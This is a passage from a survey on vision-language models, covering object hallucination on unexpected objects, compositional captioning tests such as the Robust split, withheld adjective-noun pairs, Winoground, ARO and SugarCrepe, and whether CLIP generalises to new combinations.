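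Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) compare typical and atypical objects most directly in *ORIC*. They changed the object in 50 POPE questions but kept the images and correct answers. For an image of a baseball field, for example, they asked about a vehicle instead of a bat. The F1 score of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, fell from 100 to 60.8, and that of the open model Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 98.0 to 58.3.

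A drop of 40 points on 50 questions is too large to be chance, but it overstates the effect of context. Visual difficulty may explain part of the drop, though the team argues that it can't because the images are identical. The objects are different, and a vehicle in the background may be much smaller than a bat in someone's hands.

Their full benchmark has 2,000 questions and allows a fairer comparison. To find unexpected objects, the team gave GPT-5 a list of the larger things in each picture, but not the picture, and kept the smaller objects that GPT-5 didn't predict. The table shows what percentage of the objects present each model recognised, grouped by size.

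| Object size | GPT-5, POPE | GPT-5, ORIC | Qwen3-VL-8B, POPE | Qwen3-VL-8B, ORIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 78.2 | 67.9 | 80.0 | 70.0 |
| Medium | 88.5 | 71.7 | 89.7 | 77.7 |
| Large | 94.3 | 84.3 | 96.4 | 85.2 |

The models scored 10 to 17 points lower on unexpected objects than on expected objects of similar size. This effect is clear but much smaller than 40 points. GPT-5 chose the objects based on its own predictions, which may have made the test especially hard for GPT-5, but Qwen3-VL-8B's score dropped by a similar amount.

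These errors are omissions. The team used CLIP to choose absent objects that suited the scene. GPT-5 wrongly answered "yes" to about 13% of these, but missed 29% of the unexpected objects that were present. In 2023, LLaVA made the opposite mistake of reporting absent objects. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 questions of this kind lowered its false "yes" rate from 15.3% to 10.2% but hardly changed how many present objects it missed.

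*Seeing vs. Believing* (2026) also found a gap between models and people, using 400 generated scenes such as a rabbit chasing a tiger. People answered correctly about 95% of the time and the best proprietary model 88%, while standard open models did no better than chance. Step-by-step reasoning helped, but it also led some models to reject what the picture showed because it broke the laws of physics.

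Ordinary photographs contain few scenes like this, so researchers often generate them. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) uses prompts such as a wooden boat in a modern bathroom. But image generators have their own biases. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) rejected 426 of 936 candidate images, partly because they were unclear or of poor quality, and perhaps also because the generator kept producing familiar arrangements. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) mixes generated and web images, and doesn't assume that either kind is new to the models.

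### Rare objects and objects without captions

POPE and ORIC test only MSCOCO categories, which appear in many of the captions modern models were trained on. A train in an office is unexpected, but the word "train" is still familiar to the model. On the Novel Object split, zebras are withheld from the captioner's training, so it has no familiar word for them and can make errors even when the scene isn't misleading.

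Yes-or-no questions also remove the split's main difficulty by supplying the object's name. A model that would never write "zebra" might still answer correctly when asked whether an image contains one. OpenCHAIR and nocaps are closer to the split because the captioner has to produce the object's name on its own.

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of how often the models of 2025 and 2026 hallucinate rare and common objects. *CLOSE* (2026), which describes a method for flagging likely hallucinations, offers indirect evidence. On AMBER, a benchmark with a few hundred object categories, rare objects made up 5% to 8% of all mentions but 29% to 50% of those that one of the method's four signals scored as most suspicious. More than half of the rare objects in that suspicious group were actually in the picture. Combining the four signals reduced this bias against rare objects.

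Deleting every word this signal flagged would therefore remove many correct names for rare objects. The hallucination rate might fall, but the captions would become vaguer, as happened with the printer.

OpenCHAIR could support a better test of hallucination on unfamiliar objects. More than half of its object types appear at most three times, but Ben-Kish and colleagues report one overall hallucination rate for each captioner. Sorting the results by how often each object's name occurs in a model's pretraining captions would show whether hallucination rises as captions become scarcer. This would require a model with public pretraining data, and even the rarest objects would probably have some captions.

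## Can models describe familiar objects in new combinations?

A captioner can learn the words "dog" and "skateboard" without training on any caption that mentions both. New combinations like this are more common than wholly new objects, because a few thousand familiar words can form millions of pairs and no dataset contains them all. Captioners handle new pairs of objects better than objects they have no word for, but they do badly when they have to describe an object with a colour, size or action that is unfamiliar for that object. Newer vision-language models have improved a great deal, although models can pass some of the tests used to measure this without using the image.

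### A new word and a new combination

Suppose the training captions mention blue cars and red buses but never a blue bus. The captioner has still learned to link blue things to "blue" and buses to "bus", so an image of a blue bus supports both words. But "bus" never directly follows "blue" in the training captions, so the captioner's language prior gives it a low probability there. The caption then depends on whether the image or the prior has more influence. With a held-out zebra, the image gives the word "zebra" no support, because the captioner never learned to link zebras to that word.

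Captioning a held-out object is compositional in a looser sense. The Deep Compositional Captioner, for example, had to combine information about zebras from labelled images and text with sentence patterns from captions of giraffes. But a captioner that fails this test may lack one of the parts. A failure is better evidence of difficulty combining the parts when every word and object is familiar.

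### How the Robust split holds out pairs of objects

*Neural Baby Talk* introduced the Robust split, which tests captioners on new pairs of familiar objects, such as a cat with a remote control or a dog with a skateboard. To build it, the team pooled the MSCOCO training and validation images and listed which of the 80 categories each image's captions mention. They counted how often each pair of categories occurs together, then moved pairs into the test set one at a time, starting with the rarest, while keeping at least half the instances of every category in training. The split has 110,234 training, 3,915 validation and 9,138 test images. Rohrbach and colleagues later found that most captioners hallucinate more on this split.

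The team also added an accuracy score for the new pairs. A generated caption counts as correct if it mentions both objects of a new pair that appears in at least one reference caption.

| Captioner | CIDEr, Karpathy | CIDEr, Robust | METEOR, Karpathy | METEOR, Robust | New-pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Att2In | 101.3 | 90.6 | 26.0 | 24.6 | 39.0% |
| Up-Down | 105.4 | 92.0 | 26.1 | 25.0 | 39.7% |
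| Neural Baby Talk | 107.2 | 94.1 | 27.1 | 25.2 | 42.4% |
| Neural Baby Talk, correct boxes and labels | 108.9 | 95.5 | 27.4 | 25.5 | 45.7% |

The paper describes the general drop from the Karpathy split as two to three points. That is about right for BLEU-4, which fell from 34.7 to 31.7 for Neural Baby Talk, and slightly too high for METEOR and SPICE. CIDEr fell by 11 to 13 points, which was about an eighth of Up-Down's score. Some of the drop may come from harder photographs, since the two splits have different test images. The drop is still much smaller than on held-out COCO, where Up-Down lost almost two fifths of its CIDEr score on images of withheld objects.

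The accuracy scores are harder to interpret because the paper doesn't report the accuracy of a captioner trained on the new pairs. People often mention only one of two objects, so 100% isn't a realistic target. One caption in the paper, "A bird sitting on a branch in a tree", counts as a failure because it leaves out an orange. Giving Neural Baby Talk the correct boxes and labels raised its accuracy by only 3.3 points, so detection errors didn't cause most of the missing pairs. Either the captioner was biased against mentioning both objects, or many of the pairs weren't worth mentioning.

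### Withholding "brown dog" and "woman riding"

The Robust split only requires a caption to name two objects. Nikolaus, Abdou and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Generalization in Image Captioning*, set a harder task by withholding nouns with particular adjectives or verbs. They chose 24 pairs:

- eight with colours, such as "brown dog", "white horse" and "red bus"
- eight with sizes, such as "small cat" and "big plane"
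- eight with verbs, such as a woman riding, a man eating and a bird flying.

Each of the four training sets excluded six of the pairs by leaving out images whose captions contained any of them. The filter also covered synonyms, such as "huge" for "big". No set lost more than 5% of the original images, so a shortage of data can't explain the results.

People rarely agree on which details to mention. For images with at least one reference caption containing the withheld pair, an average of only 1.57 of the five reference captions contained it. The team therefore generated five captions per image with each captioner and measured Recall@5, the share of images for which at least one caption contained the pair. The adjective or verb also had to belong to the right noun, so "a brown bench and a dog" would not count as "brown dog".

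With the pairs withheld from training, *Show, Attend and Tell* had a recall of 3.0% and Up-Down 6.5%. With nothing withheld, Up-Down's recall was 33.3%, so withholding the pairs reduced it by about four fifths. On images where all five people had used the pair, Up-Down's recall with nothing withheld was 75.2%.

The captioners usually named the objects correctly but left out the new combination. They described a small plane as a "white and green airplane", and a man eating as a man sitting with a plate of food. These captions may be true, and CHAIR and held-out F1 count only objects, so neither metric would detect the omission.

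### What ranking sentences added

Nikolaus and colleagues then tested VSE++, a model that ranks existing sentences by how well they match an image. The task was to find an image's five human captions among those of 1,000 other images. Recall was 46.3% when the pairs were withheld from training and 47.0% when they were included, so withholding them made almost no difference.

This doesn't prove that the ranking model had learned to combine the words. The team made sure each wrong caption contained only one of the two concepts. For a brown dog, a wrong caption could mention a dog or something brown, but not both. A model that looked for the two words separately, without checking which noun "brown" described, could therefore do well. The ranking model also didn't have to produce the unfamiliar phrase.

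The team trained a version of Up-Down both to write captions and to rank them. The model wrote 100 candidate captions for each image with beam search, then reordered them by the cosine similarity between the image's vector and each caption's vector. Reordering raised its recall from 6.5%, the same as Up-Down's, to 13.2%.

| Withheld pairs | Example | Up-Down | Joint model with reordering | Up-Down, nothing withheld |
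|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of an animal | brown dog | 5.4 | 13.8 | 42.7 |
| Colour of a thing | red bus | 10.9 | 26.0 | 38.7 |
| Size of an animal | small cat | 0.5 | 1.4 | 5.9 |
| Size of a thing | big plane | 0.0 | 0.8 | 33.3 |
| Verb that takes an object | woman riding | 11.6 | 20.3 | 39.6 |
| Verb without an object | bird flying | 10.3 | 16.9 | 39.5 |
| All 24 pairs | | 6.5 | 13.2 | 33.3 |

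Some of the right captions were therefore already among the 100 candidates, but the decoder had ranked them too low. Reordering the candidates wouldn't help with a held-out zebra, since it only changes the ranking of captions the decoder has already generated.

The reordered captions were also more varied. Of the joint model's captions, 93.6% did not appear in the training data, compared with 56.4% of Up-Down's. Reordering raised SPICE from 19.0 to 20.4 but lowered CIDEr from 97.0 to 92.7, probably because common wording scores higher on CIDEr.

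Every captioner that had not trained on the pairs failed almost completely at describing sizes. A large mouse is large only compared with other mice, so a captioner has to know the normal size of each kind of object. An object's size in the photograph doesn't help much, because it also depends on the distance from the camera. In MSCOCO, tables that people called small took up slightly more of the picture, on average, than those they called big.

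Nikolaus and colleagues suspect that even the fully trained captioner had not learned what "big" means. Its captions included "big plane" for 58.3% of the relevant images but "big cat" for none, as we would expect if it had mainly learned which nouns people tend to call big. If so, the scores with nothing withheld partly reflect memorised phrases, and the drop in scores from withholding a pair overstates how much understanding was lost.

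### Winoground: the same words in a different order

Researchers can't easily withhold a combination such as "brown dog" from a model trained on hundreds of millions of web captions. Most tests of vision-language models therefore measure whether a model can tell a correct caption from a wrong one made of the same or similar words. These tests check whether the model uses the structure of the sentence, but not whether the combination is new to it.

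*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 examples written by hand, each with two photographs and two captions. In one example, the captions are "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Both captions use the same words, so a model that ignores word order can't match them to the photographs.

The model scores how well each caption fits each image, which gives four scores per example. An example counts towards the group score only if both correct pairings score higher than both incorrect ones. Random scores would meet this condition one time in six (16.7%), because there are six ways to choose which two of the four scores are highest.

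People had a group score of 85.5%. The best model tested in 2022 scored 14.5% and CLIP scored 8.0%, both below chance. A model can do worse than chance if it consistently gives one photograph higher scores, whatever the caption.

Combining words is only part of the difficulty. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis finding that 19.5% of the examples need complex reasoning and 12.5% use unusual text. One caption, for instance, describes a zebra as something that "starts with Z and ends with A".

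### How good are newer models at Winoground?

*Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) reports a group score of 69.75% for GPT-4.1, an April 2025 OpenAI model that newer models have since surpassed. The best earlier result was 58.75%, from GPT-4V with specially designed prompts. The researchers couldn't test GPT-5 because it didn't provide the word probabilities that their scoring method requires.

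Zhu and colleagues also argue that the group score is too strict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct pairings score 0.9 and 0.7 and the incorrect ones 0.8 and 0.6. The example fails because 0.7 is less than 0.8. But if each caption must be matched to exactly one image, it is enough to compare the totals, and the correct matching has the higher total, 1.6 against 1.4. They call this the group matching score.

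| | Group score | Group matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 16.7 | 50.0 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 7.3 | 60.0 |
| SigLIP (L16) | 13.0 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.8 | 91.4 |
| People | 85.5 | – |

The new measure shows that CLIP had learned something about word order, which was not visible in its group score. But 60% is only ten points above chance, so it had not learned much.

GPT-4.1's 91.4%, which Zhu and colleagues describe as the first result above the human level, comes from a different measure than the human 85.5%. The people judged one image and one caption at a time, so they couldn't use the fact that the captions came in pairs. Random guessing also scores higher under GPT-4.1's measure, and both results are about 83% of the way from chance to a perfect score. People would probably score higher if they could match the captions as a set, so GPT-4.1 was close to the human level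 at best.

### ARO, and why CLIP can ignore word order

Winoground is too small to show which kinds of combination are hardest. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), which has more than 50,000 cases. In one example, the model has to choose between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" for a photograph of a horse in a field. BLIP, a captioner that hallucinated fairly little in later tests on nocaps, gave the wrong caption a probability of 81%.

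Chance is 50% on these questions. CLIP averaged 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs, while BLIP scored 66% and 56%. BLIP scored 88% and CLIP 62% when the wrong caption swapped two attributes, for example by turning a crouched cat beside an open door into an open cat beside a crouched door.

The team traces the problem to how these models are trained. CLIP learns to pick an image's caption out of a batch of mostly unrelated ones. If only one caption in the batch mentions a horse and grass, the model can find it without working out which is eating the other. In a test on MSCOCO and another dataset, scrambling the words in every caption only slightly lowered most models' performance at matching images with captions. Models can therefore do well at the usual training task without learning much about word order.

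The proposed remedy, adding scrambled captions to the training batches as wrong answers, along with very similar images, raised ARO scores considerably. But a model can also learn from such training that strange sentences are usually wrong, which would raise its ARO score whatever is in the picture.

### Passing the test without the image

*Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that a model can largely solve the ARO benchmark by ignoring the image and picking the more probable sentence. For example, "the grass is eating the horse" is implausible whatever the image shows.

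Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, found the same weakness in other benchmarks. They compared 17 CLIP models with two "blind" models that receive only the captions, one scoring them for plausibility and the other for grammar. A blind model had the best score on nine of ten benchmark tasks.

The SugarCrepe benchmark uses more sensible wrong captions. For the MSCOCO caption "Man swinging tennis racket while group of people watches", an older procedure that swaps words gives "Group swinging tennis racket while man of people watches". SugarCrepe uses ChatGPT to write "Group of people swinging tennis racket while man watches", which is unlikely but reads like a real caption. People then checked that each wrong caption was false for its image.

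The team also used the two blind models to balance the examples. For each example, they calculated how much more plausible and grammatical the right caption was than the wrong one. When more examples favored the right caption by a given amount than favored the wrong one by that amount, they removed the excess at random. Neither blind model could then beat chance on the 7,512 remaining examples. Training with scrambled captions, which had helped a lot on ARO, brought only limited gains on SugarCrepe.

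But the balancing removed only the clues that those two models could detect. *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues, 2025) trained a captioning model, then tested it on SugarCrepe without the images. The model chose the caption to which it assigned the higher probability.

| SugarCrepe task | CLIP, with the image | Captioning model, without the image |
|---|---|---|
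| Add an object | 77.2 | 97.8 |
| Add an attribute | 68.2 | 99.3 |
| Replace an object | 90.9 | 71.6 |
| Replace an attribute | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Replace a relation | 69.2 | 81.6 |
| Swap two objects | 61.4 | 74.4 |
| Swap two attributes | 64.0 | 78.4 |
| Average | 72.9 | 82.4 |

The "add" tasks are the easiest to solve without the image, partly because adding something makes the wrong caption longer. Longer captions tend to have lower total probabilities, and a text-only language model scored 92.0% on added objects when captions were compared this way. With a correction for length, its score fell to 16.3%. The captioning model also benefited from extra training on MSCOCO captions, which taught it the style of the right answers.

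These results mean that a SugarCrepe score of 80% isn't good evidence that a model can combine words correctly. CLIP may still use the image to pass, and it clearly does when an object has been replaced. Udandarao and colleagues found similar shortcuts in most of the 17 benchmarks they examined, and they recommend matching several images and captions at once, as Winoground does.

Under that design, a blind model would get a group score of 0 on Winoground. It gives each caption the same score for both images, so it can't prefer the first caption for one image and the second for the other. GPT-4.1's 69.75% is therefore much stronger evidence of progress than a high score on ARO or SugarCrepe would be.

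### The optimistic reading: CLIP can combine objects it knows

If a model had to learn every combination from examples, no dataset would be large enough. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* starts from a 2024 finding by Udandarao and others that CLIP needs exponentially more training examples of even a single concept for steady gains in performance. For example, if ten times as many examples add five points, the next five points need a hundred times the original number. Learning to combine familiar concepts would reduce the need for so many examples.

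The 2025 study used 945 nouns from the captions of two test collections to find combinations missing from CLIP's training data. An object counted as present in a training example if the caption mentioned it and an image tagger found it in the picture. The team did this for several CLIP models, with training sets of 3 million to about 400 million image-text pairs.

When a model had to find the photograph for a given caption, it did about as well on new combinations as on known ones. Finding the caption for a given photograph was slightly harder with new combinations, but performance was still high. In both tasks, success depended on how often the model had encountered each object separately, which the team summarised with a geometric mean:

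f_avg = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n)

If one object appears in a million training examples and the other in 100, their ordinary average is about 500,000, but the rare object pulls their geometric mean down to 10,000. The geometric mean predicted CLIP's performance well, so the rarer object seems to limit how well CLIP handles the pair. The team recommends balancing how often objects appear in the training data, which could help without collecting more data.

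The test has two features that make it easier than it sounds. First, a combination counts as new if its objects have never all appeared together in training, so a picture of five objects can be new even when CLIP has trained on every group of four of them. This probably helps explain why 89% to 98% of the examples counted as new when the models had to find the caption for a photograph, since the tagger picks up many background objects. Second, finding the right caption may only require recognising the objects in it, as the scrambled captions showed. The team expects that attaching the right attributes to several objects may be less predictable.

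### The sceptical reading: more data isn't enough

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, controlled which combinations image networks saw by training them from scratch on simple pictures. With n colours and n shapes, for example, a network trains on each colour with k shapes and each shape with k colours, then has to name the colour and shape in the combinations it hasn't seen.

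With n = 3 and k = 2, the networks were almost perfect on familiar combinations but often failed on new ones. On coloured digits, accuracy at recognising the digit fell by about 78%. This happened even though the team chose the best version of each network using the test images, which should have inflated the results.

They then tested whether more images of the same combinations would help. With n = 3 and k = 1, drops of 60% to 80% remained even with four times as many images. But this setting is close to impossible. If every red object is a square and every square is red, the training images don't show whether "square" refers to the shape or the colour, and adding more red squares doesn't change that.

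In the experiments on variety, the networks performed better when they trained on more of the possible combinations and when there were more colours and shapes to learn. With 25% to 75% of the combinations in training, accuracy on the rest reached 60% to 80%. With more than 75%, it passed 90% on most of the datasets.

As variety increased, the networks also came to represent a combination as a sum of its parts:

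u(red, square) = u(red) + u(square)

This makes new combinations easy, because the network can work out a blue circle from three things it already knows:

u(blue, circle) = u(blue, square) + u(red, circle) − u(red, square)

Uselis and colleagues prove that if the representations have exactly this form, and the parts are sufficiently independent, two combinations for each colour and shape are enough to classify all the others correctly. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a model can't generalise in this way unless its representations have this structure and the directions for colour and shape are at right angles.

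Large pretrained models have part of this structure. Uselis and colleagues trained classifiers on features from CLIP or DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, and could recover some properties with more than 90% accuracy from only two combinations per value. CLIP was better with colours and DINOv2 with shapes. Neither was reliable for every property, and both did better when the classifier was trained on more combinations.

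Web data may not be varied enough to teach models to describe familiar objects in new combinations. Most combinations of common nouns and adjectives never occur in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million image-text pairs. "Tiny seat" and "melted apple" are among the rare or missing ones.

### Can both readings be right?

| | Optimistic reading | Sceptical reading |
|---|---|---|
| Models | CLIP models trained on web data | small networks trained from scratch, plus CLIP and DINO |
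| Pictures | real photographs with several objects | simple pictures, usually of one object |
| What is new | which objects appear together | which properties one object has |
| Task | find the matching caption or photograph | name both properties |
| Result | almost as good on new combinations as on known ones | large drops unless training covers most combinations |

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because one tests combinations of objects and the other tests combinations of colour and shape. Two objects usually occupy different parts of a photograph, so a model can recognise each one separately. A colour and a shape belong to the same object, so a model trained on only certain pairings may never learn to separate them.

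The captioning results follow the same pattern. Up-Down named both objects in about 40% of the Robust split's new pairs, but used only 6.5% of the adjectives and verbs that Nikolaus and colleagues withheld. The scores aren't directly comparable, but the second task was more lenient because it allowed five attempts per image.

The optimistic reading therefore seems right for naming familiar objects that have never appeared together, while the sceptical one fits attributes and relations better. However, the sceptical evidence comes mainly from small networks and CLIP-like models, and GPT-4.1's result on Winoground shows that larger models have become much better at relations. GPT-4.1's training data isn't public, so nobody outside OpenAI can check how many of the Winoground combinations were new to it.

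A better test would ask a model to describe photographs of pairs, such as "brown dog", that never occur in the public collection it was trained on. Searching a collection for what is missing has already worked for objects. Extending the search to colours, sizes and actions would need a tagger that can reliably find them in hundreds of millions of images.
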